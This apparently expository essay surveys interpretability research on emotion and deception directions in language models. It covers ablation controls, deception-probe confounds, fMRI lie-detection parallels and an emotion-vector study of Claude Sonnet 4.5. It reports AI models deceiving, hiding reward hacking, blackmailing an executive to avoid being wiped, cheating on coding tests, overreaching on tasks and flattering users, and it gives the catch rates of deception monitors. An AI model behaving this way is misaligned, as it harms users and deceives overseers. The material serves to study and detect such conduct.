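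Removing two subspaces of the same dimension may not disturb a model equally. Researchers often remove a subspace, meaning all the directions that can be made by combining a few chosen ones, and compare the effect with that of removing a random subspace of the same dimension. But activations are not spread evenly across directions. Seven directions calculated from real text may carry many times as much of the activation as seven random ones, in which case removing them changes the model far more.

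Let *h* be the activation at a token and *Ph* the part of it that lies in the subspace. Removing a fraction *β* of that part gives

*h*′ = *h* − *βPh*

and the size of the change, as a share of the activation's squared length, is

*β*² × |*Ph*|² / |*h*|²

Researchers can match two removals by adjusting *β* until this number is the same for both.

### Emotion directions and the mood of a tweet

Khan, Bin Ather and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, used this method to test whether emotion vectors help a model tell positive text from negative. They studied two small Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 billion and 3 billion parameters. They used 7,417 labelled Reddit comments to calculate vectors for joy, love, excitement, gratitude, sadness, anger, fear and disgust. The eight vectors add up to zero, so they span at most seven dimensions.

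The directions contained information about sentiment. A probe given only a tweet's scores along them correctly classified it as positive or negative 89% of the time in the smaller model and 91% in the larger, compared with 53–54% for random directions. To test whether the models *used* this information, Khan and colleagues removed the seven-dimensional subspace and had the models classify 600 tweets.

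| | 0.5B model | 3B model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with nothing removed | 87.17% | 87.50% |
| After removing the whole emotion subspace | 77.83% | 77.83% |
| After removing a random subspace | 86.39% | 87.04% |
| After removing an equally large part of the emotion subspace | 84.00% | 85.94% |
| Extra loss compared with random removal, in points | 2.39 | 1.10 |

Removing the whole emotion subspace lowered scores by 9.33 and 9.67 points, while removing a random one lowered them by less than a point. But removing the emotion subspace also disturbed the activations more. It changed 4.66% of the activation's squared length in the smaller model and 8.10% in the larger, compared with 0.77% and 0.35% for random subspaces. Because the disturbance was about 6 times as large in the smaller model and 23 times as large in the larger, the drops in score alone don't show that emotion directions matter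 ten or twenty times as much as random ones.

Khan and colleagues therefore removed only part of the emotion subspace, choosing *β* separately for each tweet. Judging by the average sizes, *β* must have been around 0.4 in the smaller model and 0.2 in the larger. They compared the results with those from 50 random subspaces. The extra loss shrank to 2.39 and 1.10 points, or about 14 and 7 tweets out of 600.

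These effects are small but probably real, at least in the smaller model. Both remained statistically significant after correction for the study's eight comparisons. Stricter confidence intervals excluded zero for the smaller model but not for the larger. Khan and colleagues call the analysis exploratory because they had already looked at results for these tweets. On 600 sentences from film reviews, the extra losses were 0.66 and 0.57 points, and neither was significant after correction.

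The 9-point losses still stand, but the matched comparison shows that much of the gap between them and the losses from random removal may come from how much of the activation the emotion subspace carries. A random subspace is also a fairly weak control, because it mostly misses the directions along which activations vary. Seven directions calculated from another property of real text, such as topic or formality, would be a harder test. Khan and colleagues recommend this kind of control for future work.

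Khan and colleagues found that some random directions had larger effects than an emotion direction in their steering experiments. They subtracted the average of the four unpleasant emotion directions from the average of the four pleasant ones and added the result to the activations. In the larger model, at the highest strength, this changed the balance between the answers "positive" and "negative" on tweets by 0.28 on a logarithmic scale, while the strongest of 50 random directions changed it by 0.59. After they removed a pattern common in neutral text from the emotion directions, the effect rose to 1.21, well above that of every random direction.

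Even this stronger result doesn't show that "emotion" is the right word. Khan and colleagues also calculated a direction that separates positive from negative tweets, and 57–59% of its squared length lay inside the emotion subspace. Removing that subspace therefore removed much of the positive–negative direction too. They conclude that their results do not establish a uniquely emotional mechanism. A more specific test would leave the positive–negative direction in place and remove only what distinguishes fear from anger or joy from gratitude. If the models still classified tweets just as well, the distinctions between individual emotions would not have been contributing.

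### Suppressing "deception"

An uncertain label matters more when researchers use it to interpret what a model says about itself. In *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing*, Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt (2025) told a 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama to focus on its own focus and keep feeding its output back into its input. Then they asked it to answer honestly whether it was subjectively conscious in that moment.

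While the model answered, the researchers steered it with sparse autoencoder features whose labels mentioned deception or roleplay, such as "Tactical deception and misdirection methods". In each trial they suppressed or amplified two to four of these features. The model said it was conscious in 96% of the 50 trials with suppression and 16% of the 50 with amplification.

If the features represent the model's own deception, the result suggests that it was being deceptive when it denied being conscious. Berg and colleagues say that the result, taken at face value, implies that models may be roleplaying their denials rather than their claims. They do not conclude that the models are conscious. They also make a good argument against the most obvious sceptical explanation, that the model claimed experience because it was playing a part to please the user. If that were true, amplifying roleplay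 should have produced more claims, but it produced fewer.

Berg and colleagues also tested the model on 817 questions designed to catch common misconceptions. Its answers were truthful 44% of the time with suppression and 20% with amplification. This fits the label, but comparing the two interventions with each other doesn't show whether suppression made the model more truthful than usual or amplification made it less so. With control prompts, such as one about Roman history, the model never claimed experience under either intervention. Steering also had no consistent effect on violent, sexual or other content that models learn to avoid. They did not report steering random features by the same amount.

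The replies suggest that the features might instead represent deception as a topic. With the features amplified, the model once answered, "I am a machine designed to maintain the illusion of awareness." A model trying to deceive probably wouldn't volunteer this. It sounds more like a model that has begun to talk *about* deception. One of the features had a label about concealing an artificial nature, so amplifying it might also make the model more likely to mention machines.

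Another possibility is that the intervention weakens a trained disclaimer. In *Who Put the I in AI?*, Šekrst (2026) traced denials of consciousness through the training of a small version of OLMo 2. The phrase "as an AI language model" occurred 0.28 times per billion tokens in a large collection of web text similar to what the model first learned from, and roughly 2,400 to 2,900 times per billion in the example conversations used later. The finished model denied being conscious in 23 of 25 replies when asked directly, but claimed to be conscious in 19 of 25 when told to ignore its guidelines and answer plainly. Šekrst argues that a trained denial is no better as evidence than a trained claim. If so, weakening the denial doesn't reveal a more honest answer.

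Other researchers increased such claims by removing a direction with a different name. *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs* (2026) reports that after a direction linked to refusing harmful requests was removed, the models attributed more mind to chatbots, and also to animals, technology and natural objects. *Theory of Mind and Self-Attributions of Mentality are Dissociable in LLMs* (2026) reports that removing such directions did not improve the models' reasoning about other people's thoughts. The removal therefore seems to affect which things the models credit with a mind, rather than their social reasoning in general.

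### Separating the explanations

Each explanation of the result from Berg and colleagues predicts something that the others don't, or at least not as strongly.

| What suppression might do | What else should happen |
|---|---|
| Stop the model from lying | A belief probe indicates "conscious" even before suppression, while the model is still denying it |
| Change what the model represents as true | The probe switches from "not conscious" to "conscious" along with the answer |
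| Make deception and machines less prominent as topics | The model also starts to claim a body or a childhood |
| Weaken trained disclaimers | The model also attributes more mind to other chatbots |
| Make the model say "yes" more readily | It also says yes when asked whether it *lacks* experience |
| Disrupt the model in some general way | Random features of the same strength have a similar effect |

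The last four predictions can be tested with only new questions and a random control, but the first two require a way to read what the model represents as true. For this reason, Kaiser and Enderby (2026), in *No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience in Large Language Models*, suggest combining steering with belief probes. They propose that suppressing the features may make the model believe it is sentient, rather than stop it from lying about a belief it already had.

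Researchers have already run the probes without steering. They trained them on questions with known answers, such as whether humans can get bruises, and included cases where they had ordered the model to say yes or no regardless of the truth. The most reliable probe could also detect some untruthful denials. When a Qwen model denied knowing how certain kinds of fraud work, for example, the probe indicated that the model did know. But when models denied being sentient, the probe generally classified the denials as truthful.

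Kaiser and Enderby also tried a self-referential prompt like the one Berg and colleagues used, on a slightly older 70-billion-parameter Llama. The average probability that the model would answer "yes" to questions about its own sentience rose from 0.22 to 0.45, while the probe's average rose only from 0.20 to 0.22. This counts against the idea that the prompt reveals a belief the model had been hiding, but it is not decisive. The rise in "yes" answers came largely from a few questions, and a probe trained on questions like the one about bruises may not work for consciousness. Telling the model to answer yes changed the readings of two other kinds of probe much more than it changed this one's.

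Steering can change a probe's score directly when both use the same activations. A linear probe with weights *w* gives activations *h* the score *w*·*h* plus a constant. If steering adds *s* times a direction *d* to those activations, the score changes by *s*(*w*·*d*), whatever the question was. Unless *w* and *d* are at right angles, the probe can appear to detect a new belief when it has only detected the steering. Researchers can check for this by asking about familiar facts while the same features are suppressed. If the probe then also indicates that humans can breathe underwater, its reading on consciousness is not reliable evidence of what the model believes.

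## Whether the state belongs to the model or to what it reads

Steering could not settle whether a "deception" feature in Llama represented the model's own deception or deception as a topic. The same doubt applies to any label for an emotion or a motive, because a language model learns from text about many people's feelings and plans, and much of what it processes in use is about someone other than the model.

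Suppose a deception feature is active on the sentence "The backup finished without errors", which is false. That could happen in several situations:

| Situation | Whose deception it is |
|---|---|
| A user pastes in a news story about an engineer who wrote the sentence to hide a failure | A third person's |
| A user writes the sentence, and the model has seen a log that contradicts it | The user's |
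| A user asks for a scene in which an engineer lies to her boss | A fictional character's |
| The model ran the backup, saw it fail, and writes the sentence to the user | The model's |

Someone monitoring a model for dishonesty cares only about the last row. But the label "deception" fits all four rows, so a feature that responds to all of them could pass every test of whether its label is accurate.

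A probe can detect deception even in the activations of a model that is only reading about it. *AgentDecept* (2026) took transcripts of Google's Gemini working as an agent, some of which contained falsification, and replayed them through a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash. A probe on GLM's activations scored a transcript with falsification above one without it 97.9% of the time. It was less effective as an alarm, catching 57% of the falsifying transcripts with a cut-off that wrongly flagged 2% of neutral turns, and only 19% with a cut-off that wrongly flagged 1%.

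This is possible because a language model's activations at a token depend on the text up to that point, not on who chose the words. If GLM had written the same false report at the same point in the conversation, its activations would have been the same. The difference is how likely GLM was to write it, which researchers can calculate from the probabilities it gives each token. If GLM would almost never have produced that report, the probe's score is weak evidence of GLM's own inclination to deceive.

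### Feeling pain and seeing it

Neuroscientists faced a similar problem when they studied empathy. For *Empathy for pain involves the affective but not sensory components of pain* (2004), Tania Singer and colleagues scanned volunteers while they received a painful stimulus, and again while a signal indicated that a loved one in the same room was receiving one. The loved one was the volunteer's romantic partner and the signal was a symbol on a screen, according to *Evidence for mirror systems in emotions*.

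The volunteers' own pain and another person's pain both activated the anterior insula and the front part of the anterior cingulate, more strongly in people who scored higher on empathy. Only the volunteers' own pain activated several regions that process bodily sensation. Singer and colleagues concluded that people share the unpleasantness of another's pain but not the sensation. Someone who saw only the two shared regions in a scan couldn't tell whose pain it was.

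The shared activity may not represent pain. *Individual differences in vicarious pain as a shift in the self–other boundary* describes two recent challenges to the idea that it does. Some researchers think it reflects something more general, such as arousal. Others think the same region contains different patterns for felt and observed pain, which look alike only when researchers measure just the region's overall activity.

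Krishnan, Woo and colleagues tested the second possibility in *Somatic and vicarious pain are represented by dissociable multivariate brain patterns* (2016). They applied heat of 46, 47 or 48°C to the forearms and feet of 28 participants. They also showed the participants pictures of injured hands and feet and asked them to imagine the injuries happening to their own bodies. After each trial, participants rated the intensity of the pain they had felt or imagined.

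The researchers already had a whole-brain pattern for physical pain from earlier work. They trained a second pattern to predict the picture ratings, testing it each time on a person it hadn't been trained on. The table shows how often each pattern gave the higher score to the more intense of two levels.

| | Strong or weak heat | More or less painful pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern for physical pain | 100% | 32% (not significantly different from guessing) |
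| Pattern for observed pain | 64% (not significantly different from guessing) | 100% |

An ordinary subtraction still found strong activity in the anterior insula and the dorsal anterior cingulate in both conditions. Where that activity overlapped, patterns trained on one kind of pain could not predict the intensity of the other. In a further study, the pattern for physical pain responded more to electric shocks than to pictures in all 15 people.

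Krishnan and colleagues tested 28 people, so they could easily have missed a weak connection between the two kinds of pain, and they say their method was not designed to find shared patterns as sensitively as possible. The second pattern might also track how gruesome a picture looks. Other evidence is mixed. *Evidence for mirror systems in emotions* cites recordings of single neurons in the anterior cingulate that were active both when a person felt pain and when they saw someone else in pain. But *Hypnotic analgesia reduces brain responses to pain seen in others* recounts that people born unable to feel pain still show activity in the insula and cingulate when they see others hurt, so the response doesn't depend on having felt pain.

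The experiment shows what a test for a language model would need. Researchers who find a direction for fear in stories about frightened characters have trained something like the second pattern. To learn whether it also tracks a state of the model's own, they would need cases in which the model is in that state, and nobody has an equivalent of the heated plate. (The question of whose emotion an emotion vector tracks is a case of this.)

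### Lies told on instruction

Lie detection with fMRI has the opposite difficulty. The person in the scanner is certainly the one speaking, but may not be lying in the ordinary sense. In many experiments, researchers told participants when to lie. *Meta-analytic connectivity modelling of deception-related brain regions* points out that these participants never have to decide whether to be truthful, and neither gain nor risk much. They also aren't fooling the experimenter, who told them to lie.

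Deception doesn't require a false statement. In the experiment described in *The neural basis of deception in strategic interactions*, people were free to lie or not, and some told the truth because they expected the other player not to believe it. A classifier trained to separate false statements from true ones would miss this kind of deception.

Lee, Niu and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing deception from its confounds*, also let people choose whether to lie. Each of 33 people saw two ways of dividing money, such as $10 for themselves and $7 for a partner, or the reverse. The partner couldn't see the amounts but had to pick an option, so the person in the scanner sent a message such as "Option A will earn you more money than B", which was sometimes a lie. In a control game, the payoffs were the same but the messages only expressed a preference, such as "I prefer that you choose option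 A", so people could be just as selfish without deceiving anyone.

A classifier trained on the first game could tell a person's average scan during lies from their average scan during truths 78.8% of the time. When the researchers applied it to the control game, it separated selfish from generous choices 69.7% of the time, and the difference in accuracy wasn't statistically significant. It did no better than chance at telling lies from honest but selfish messages. Much of what it detected was probably selfishness or something correlated with it, though the first game alone would have made it look like a lie detector.

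Lee and colleagues then partly repaired the classifier. Let *w* be its list of weights, one per voxel, and let *c* record how strongly each voxel's activity rises with selfish choices in the control game. They replaced *w* with

*w*′ = *w* − [(*w*·*c*) / (*c*·*c*)] *c*

This makes *w*′·*c* equal zero, so in the data used for the correction, the new score no longer rises with selfishness. On single decisions, the corrected classifier scored a lie above a truth 56.0% of the time, almost the same as before (56.6%). It could now also tell lies from merely selfish messages, though only 53.3% of the time. So the scans seemed to contain some information specific to lying, but far too little to judge a single statement. The correction removes only the confounds that the control game includes. If lying made people more nervous than selfishness did, the classifier could still be detecting nervousness.

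### A brain scan offered in court

In 2012 an American appeals court upheld a trial judge's decision to keep the results of an fMRI lie test from a jury, in an opinion written by Stranch (2012), *United States v. Lorne Semrau*. Lorne Semrau, a psychologist who ran two companies treating nursing-home patients, was charged with overbilling public health insurance. He wanted an expert, Steven Laken, to testify that a scan showed Semrau was telling the truth when he said he had acted in good faith. The trial judge refused, and the jury convicted Semrau on three counts.

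Laken's company had tested its method on volunteers who, for example, pretended to steal a ring or a watch and earned a little money if their lie went undetected. He reported accuracies between 86% and 97%, but conceded that a study of a more elaborate mock crime had reached only 71%. Nobody had tested the method on people accused of real crimes, who could go to prison if the scan indicated they were lying.

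The first scan, about billing codes, classified Semrau as truthful, and the second, about another set of charges, classified him as deceptive. Laken thought tiredness had affected the second scan, so he repeated it with shorter questions, and this time Semrau passed. Laken said the test had a "huge false positive problem", since in one study it had classified only 6% of truthful people as truthful. He also wrote in his report that a "deceptive" result was accurate only 6% of the time. A statistician told the court this was mathematically wrong. The 6% was the share of truthful people who passed the test, which is different from the probability that someone who failed it was lying.

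The court excluded the evidence on two independent grounds. First, the evidence was not scientifically reliable enough, because researchers had not established error rates outside the laboratory and Semrau's tests differed from those in the studies. Second, it was more likely to mislead the jury than to help it, partly because the scan could not show whether any particular answer was true. Stanford Law School's *Hot News! 6th Circuit Affirms in US v. Semrau* (2012) called this the right decision given what was known at the time.

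Stranch also doubted whether anyone *could* measure the error rate for real lies, since only Semrau knew whether he was lying. To test a lie detector on real lies, researchers need another way to find out which statements were lies, and they most want a detector when they have no other way.

Courts elsewhere have been more willing to use brain data. *Inferring Mental States from Brain Data* describes how police laboratories in India use "brain mapping", which looks for an electrical response to details of a crime that only someone involved should recognise. Forensic scientists there have strongly criticised it, but some defendants have asked for it, hoping to clear their names in a system with long delays and a record of police violence. The article argues that brain mapping should be compared with existing methods, such as judging witnesses by their manner, which are also poor. The same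 argument can be made for a weak deception probe, if people treat its output as a reason to investigate further.

### Features for lying and power-seeking

*Scaling Monosemanticity*, published by Anthropic in May 2024, reported features for lying, deception and power-seeking in Claude 3 Sonnet. These attracted attention because the company was selling that model. The researchers warned readers not to conclude much from the existence of such features. They pointed out that a model can contain information about lying, or even be able to lie, without deceiving anyone in practice.

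*Scaling Monosemanticity* also reports that many of its features respond both to instances of a thing and to discussion of it. One, for example, is active on computer code with a security flaw and on text about security flaws. This is impressive evidence of abstraction, but it makes such a feature a poor guide to whose behaviour is involved. A power-seeking feature that generalised equally well would respond to a history of coups, and perhaps also to a model quietly giving itself extra permissions.

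Two years later, developers were using similar features to study their own models' misconduct. Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview with a report, called a system card, that describes large-scale monitoring of activations during training and an analysis of "overly aggressive actions". According to *White-Box Interpretability*, an online summary of the card, the features had labels such as "strategic manipulation", "avoiding suspicion" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing".

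The incidents look more ordinary than the scheming these labels suggest. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* describes early versions of the model taking reckless and deceptive actions to achieve goals that users had given them. When someone asked the model to end one evaluation job, for example, it shut down others as well. Anthropic's risk report acknowledges that the model is willing to misbehave to complete difficult tasks, but the company says it does not believe the model has dangerous goals of its own.

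The company reached a similar conclusion about two later models, Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic's system card for them describes incidents in fewer than 0.01% of monitored responses, aimed at completing the user's task rather than at any independent goal. Anthropic found no long-term strategic deception in its monitoring. The company has an interest in the milder interpretation, and monitoring can miss things, but the interpretation is at least consistent with the features. "Avoiding suspicion" describes how a model acts, and a model might act that way to finish a coding task or to gain power over its developers. Researchers can't distinguish these motives from a concealment feature alone, so they have to look at what the model uses the concealment to do.

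A feature for wrongdoing could also be active because a model recognises that an action *would* be wrong. In that case, its activation might help stop the model from taking the action.

### Concealment and confession

An independent researcher looked for signs of concealment in a 70-billion-parameter Llama that others had trained to exploit flaws in an automated scoring system and to hide that it was doing so. The data consisted of 3,573 pairs of replies to the same prompts, one concealing the model's objective and one confessing it. The researcher averaged the activations over each reply and compared 65,536 sparse autoencoder features. Forty-three passed a Bonferroni correction as more active on concealment. (At least one of the five listed as examples has a *p*-value above the stated threshold, so the exact number is doubtful.)

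Judging by the passages that most strongly activated them, one of these features seems to respond to stock phrases such as "As an AI language model, I'm designed to…", and another to praise such as "That's an excellent question", followed by a change of subject. An assistant could use either to avoid a question, but honest assistants also use them often.

The difference appeared when the researcher measured the replies alone, and disappeared when the average covered the whole conversation. The researcher took this to mean that the signal is in the reply. That may be right, but including the prompt in the average would weaken the signal anyway, because both replies in a pair follow the same prompt. If the reply makes up a fifth of the conversation, a difference confined to the reply shrinks to a fifth of its size. The published code also ran the replies through the model without the questions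 they answered, so the input contained no user to conceal anything from. A better test would run the whole conversation through the model and average only over the reply.

The most useful check repeated the analysis on the original Llama, before anyone had trained it to conceal. The feature for praise already showed half the difference there (0.020, compared with 0.040 after training). Another feature, which hadn't passed the correction, showed a larger difference before the training than after it. Those differences must come at least partly from the wording, because the original model had no hidden objective. A third feature showed almost no difference before training and a clear one afterwards, so it is the best candidate for something the training created. It might still respond to phrases the model had learned to write, rather than to an intention to hide something.

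### When a model is told to deceive

Many deception probes take the same shortcut as the early fMRI experiments. Researchers tell a model to be honest or deceptive, then train a probe to separate the resulting activations. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) cites work by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues in which such probes scored deceptive replies above honest ones at least 96% of the time, in situations not included in the training data.

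Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) found in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* that such probes also flag replies that aren't deceptive. The choice of instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in the probes' performance. The researchers conclude that the probes capture an intention to deceive rather than the content of particular lies, and recommend a separate probe for each type of deception. But the intention in the training data comes from an instruction, so a probe might miss a model that deceives without being instructed to.

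Training a probe only on honest replies creates a different ambiguity, which *The Truth Was Never Gone* works out exactly. When a task calls for truthful answers, the true answer is always the one the task prescribes, so a probe trained on such tasks might be detecting either. The two differ when the task calls for a false answer. If there are only two possible answers, the probe then favours the prescribed answer whenever it doesn't favour the true one, so its scores for detecting each must add up to one. A probe that scores only 0.3 as a truth detector is therefore a fairly good detector of the prescribed answer, with a score of 0.7.

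Roleplay also makes the test cases uncertain. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) gives an example from MASK, a set of prompts for measuring honesty. The prompt casts the model as a secret service agent who must hide a security breach from the president. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured the president that the documents were safe, but it also described its own posture and facial expression, as if writing a scene in a novel. When the researchers asked Gemini who would write such prompts, it very often guessed an AI researcher. A model that thinks it is writing fiction for a researcher isn't trying to deceive anyone, even if its character lies.

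In another test, a user tells the model that a correct answer to a biology question will help build a weapon, and asks it to answer with a single letter. Gemma 3 often gave a wrong letter, then told the user it had done so on purpose. The wrong letter alone looks like a deliberate lie, but Smith and colleagues think the model was probably trying to refuse while still following the format instruction.

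A prompt can also change what a model treats as true. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, they found it hard to get Gemini to admit otherwise. They suggest that this is better described as a changed belief than as a lie. By contrast, after MASK prompts, a single request to stop roleplaying was almost always enough to get the model to admit the truth.

### Comparisons that separate the cases

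Researchers can tell many of these explanations apart by changing one thing at a time. The examples below continue the story of the failed backup.

| Comparison | Example | What it helps to separate |
|---|---|---|
| Own reply or quoted text | The false report is the model's reply, or part of an email that a user pastes in | The model's part in the conversation from deceptive text in general |
| Uninstructed or instructed | The model hides the failure unprompted, or because the operator told it to | The model's initiative from obedience |
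| Real task or fiction | The model reports on its own backup, or writes a scene about an engineer's | A reply meant to be believed from a performance |
| After or before training | The same conversation goes through the current model and an earlier copy | What the training added from what was already there |
| Listener who can check or can't | The user has access to the log, or doesn't | A fixed reaction from one that allows for what the user will believe |

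For the first comparison, researchers can paste a false report into the model's side of the conversation, but that only shows how the model processes a lie attributed to it. They learn more by letting the model write freely and reading its activations just before the reply begins. If a feature is active at that point in conversations where the model goes on to lie, and inactive in matched conversations where it goes on to tell the truth, the words of the lie can't have caused the activation.

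Whether deception is instructed may also turn out to matter little. *The Truth Was Never Gone* reports an apparent difference between models instructed to deceive and models that had learned to deceive for reward, but the difference did not reappear in other model families when the behaviour was matched. If that holds more widely, probes trained on instructed lies would be more likely to detect uninstructed ones. Operators' instructions also matter in practice. Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.1 reports that, under pressure, the model complies more often than recent Claude models do with prompts that ask it to assert things it knows to be false.

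Researchers could also apply Lee and colleagues' correction by training a probe on the model's own deceptive and honest replies, measuring which activations rise when the model merely reads about deception, and removing the corresponding direction from the probe. If the corrected probe no longer worked, the original had probably been detecting the topic of deception.

### The missing confirmed cases

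All of these comparisons are easy with full access to a model. A researcher can run thousands of versions of the failed-backup scenario in an afternoon and save copies of the model throughout training. Neuroscientists cannot compare a person with a copy of that person who never learned to lie.

But to test a detector of strategic deception, researchers also need examples they can confidently label as strategic deception, and Smith and colleagues argue that nobody has enough. They borrow a distinction from research on animals. An opossum that plays dead deceives by reflex, while a poker player bluffs to make an opponent believe something false. If researchers train a model to give wrong answers whenever the user is called Alice, they know what they trained it to do. But the model may be more like the opossum than the poker player, so it isn't automatically a confirmed case of strategic deception.

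When a model writes in its reasoning that it intends to mislead someone and then does so, Smith and colleagues consider it generally unambiguous to label the response deceptive. But a detector tested only on such cases might have learned to recognise written plans to deceive, which people can already read. It could fail on a model that deceives without writing down a plan. Testing whether a model says things it knows are false is easier than testing for deception, but researchers still have to establish what the model believes and decide whether a line of fiction counts as false.

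The best remaining evidence comes from behaviour across many versions of the same situation. If a model hides the failed backup only when the user can't see the log, and stops when the user becomes suspicious, it is probably considering what the user will believe. Researchers could reasonably label those replies as deception and use them to test a probe. They still wouldn't know whether the model wanted to finish the task, avoid a poor rating or keep its access to the server, because it might hide the failure in the same circumstances for any of these reasons.

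## Emotion vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5, tested against each pitfall

Researchers have studied emotions in language models more thoroughly than deception. Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic published the most extensive study so far, of Claude Sonnet 4.5, in April 2026. Adding some of the emotion vectors they found to the model's activations made it much more likely to cheat at programming or to blackmail someone. The study covers every stage of a reverse inference, from labelling a direction to using the label to explain what a model did.

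### From stories to vectors

The researchers built the vectors in five steps:

1. They listed 171 emotion words, from "afraid" to "worthless".
2. They had Sonnet 4.5 write paragraph-long stories about characters feeling each emotion, with 12 stories on each of 100 topics, or 205,200 in all. The instructions banned the emotion word and its direct synonyms.
3. They ran the stories through the model and averaged the activations within each story from the 50th token on, by which point the emotion should be clear.
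4. They averaged these results over all the stories for one emotion and subtracted the average over all emotions.
5. They ran emotionally neutral dialogues through the model and found the main components along which its activations varied. They took enough components to explain half the variation and removed them from every emotion vector.

If *m*ₑ is the average for emotion *e*, *m* the average over all emotions, and *p*₁, *p*₂, … the neutral components, steps 4 and 5 are

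*u*ₑ = *m*ₑ − *m*

*v*ₑ = *u*ₑ − (*u*ₑ·*p*₁)*p*₁ − (*u*ₑ·*p*₂)*p*₂ − …

Most of the analyses use a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model. Every topic appears equally often with every emotion, so the vector for anger can't simply be a vector for quarrels between neighbours.

### Requests that never name the emotion

The team first checked the vectors on a large collection of other documents, and the passages that most strongly activated each vector fitted its label. They then wrote 12 requests that imply an emotion without naming it. In one, a user whose dog has died doesn't know what to do with its things. They measured the activations at the colon after "Assistant", just before the reply. The expected vector generally stood out, although "loving" was active on all 12, perhaps because the model was about to write something kind.

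A stricter test varied only a number in the prompt. One prompt read "I just took {X} mg of tylenol for my back pain", with doses ranging from safe to dangerous. In another, the user had taken either 1,000 or 8,000 mg, felt great and wanted help getting more. The early layers showed no clear difference between these two doses. In later layers the "terrified" vector was more active for the larger dose, especially at the colon before the reply. Since the rest of the wording was identical, the vector must be responding to what the dose means.

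### Choosing between activities

To see whether the vectors were related to the model's preferences, the researchers asked it to choose between pairs of activities from a set of 64, showing each pair in both orders. They turned the choices into Elo scores, the rating system used in chess. "Be trusted with something important to someone" scored 2465, while helping to defraud elderly people scored 583. Activation of the "blissful" vector on an activity's description correlated at 0.71 with the activity's score, and that of the "hostile" vector at −0.74.

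They then steered the model while it read half of the activities. Adding the "blissful" vector raised those activities' Elo scores by an average of 212 points, and adding "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity that starts level with its rival would win about 77% of the time with "blissful" added and 15% with "hostile". Across 35 vectors, the steering effect correlated at 0.85 with how well each vector had predicted preferences.

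Those correlations depend partly on the 16 activities classed as unsafe or misaligned. Without them, the published scores give weaker correlations of about 0.49 and −0.51. Some weakening is normal when the range of scores narrows, but the "hostile" vector may also be responding to the hostile people in those activities. Helping someone stalk a former partner activates it more than any other activity on the list.

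A model may also prefer something without associating it with pleasure. *Do bots feel bad?* (Williams, 2026) argues that this study and two similar ones don't separate pleasant and unpleasant states from related things such as preferences and value judgments. For example, the top-rated activity, openly admitting uncertainty, activated "blissful" slightly less than translating text did, although translation scored about 1,300 points lower. The model may prefer admitting uncertainty simply because it treats honesty as important.

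The steering result is also hard to interpret. The researchers changed the activations on the description of each activity, so the model may have chosen the steered activities because it misread them. Under weaker "blissful" steering, when the researchers asked the model to describe defrauding elderly people, it called this "a delightful and heartwarming activity". At the strength used in the preference experiment, its reply no longer mentioned fraud.

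### Blackmail, cheating and flattery

The experiments on misconduct used much weaker steering. In one, the model plays Alex, an AI that handles a company's email. Alex learns that it will be wiped in seven minutes and that the executive in charge is having an affair. The team used an earlier version of Sonnet 4.5 here because the final version was too likely to notice that it was being tested.

In another experiment, the model had to write code that passed a set of tests, but no honest solution could pass them all. It could say so, or it could cheat (called reward hacking), for example by writing code that worked only on the test cases. The table gives the steering strength as a fraction of the average length of the model's activations.

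| | No steering | Add "desperate" | Subtract "desperate" | Add "calm" | Subtract "calm" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blackmail, strength 0.05 | 22% | 72% | 0% | 0% | 66% |
| Cheating on one coding task, strength 0.05 | 30% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Cheating on seven coding tasks, strength 0.1 | – | about 70% | about 5% | about 10% | about 65% |

Other vectors had less predictable effects. Adding either "happy" or "sad" made blackmail less common. Adding a little anger made blackmail more common, but adding a lot led the model to tell the whole company about the affair, so it lost its leverage. Subtracting "nervous" also increased blackmail, and the model then expressed few moral doubts.

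In tests of sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, adding the "happy", "loving" or "calm" vector made the model more sycophantic, and subtracting them made it less sycophantic but harsher. One user believed their paintings predicted the future. The unsteered model politely disagreed, but with the "loving" vector added at strength 0.1, it suggested the user might have "extraordinary intuition".

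### What "functional emotions" means

Sofroniew and colleagues describe these results as evidence of functional emotions. By this they mean the model expresses itself and behaves in ways modelled on a person under the influence of an emotion, and that internal representations of emotion concepts help produce this behaviour. They say this does not imply the model feels anything.

The researchers also found no lasting emotional state. The emotion vectors mostly follow whatever emotion is relevant to the next few words, whereas a person who gets terrible news is still sad while reading a cheerful sentence. They looked for a lasting state by training a classifier on dialogues in which a speaker had one of 15 emotions and often didn't show it. When the speaker was talking about a neutral topic, the classifier was right 39% of the time, compared with 7% for guessing. But the ordinary documents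 that activated it most strongly had little emotional content, so the researchers concluded it had probably learned quirks of its training data.

The researchers do not rule out a lasting state that their methods missed. A language model can look back at earlier text, so it might keep track of an emotion without representing it at every token. They also acknowledge that the vectors may reflect peculiarities of the artificial stories, and that many other factors contribute to blackmail and cheating. They add that human emotions involve a body and a single point of view, both of which the model lacks.

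In *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, Goldenberg (2026) objects to the word "functional". Emotions in people and animals reorganise attention, decision speed and motivation, and Goldenberg argues that Claude's representations change its output without doing this. The objection is strongest when people forget the narrow definition. Williams quotes a speech in which Chris Olah, an author of the study, described internal states that "functionally mirror joy, satisfaction, fear, grief, and unease". A listener could easily take this to mean more than the experiments support.

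### How selective the vectors are

The study provides many correlations and striking examples but no false alarm rate, so someone who sees a strong "desperate" reading in a new conversation can't calculate from the paper how likely the conversation is to involve desperation.

To find many of the examples, the researchers ranked more than 6,000 test transcripts by each vector's average activation on the assistant's words, then examined the top 50. They also looked at the strongest activations in transcripts from the model's training. Most of these occurred where the task called for emotional writing or where the model was reading about an emotional situation. The paper focuses on the exceptions, such as the "panicked" vector becoming active when a document listed 20 customers and the model had counted 21.

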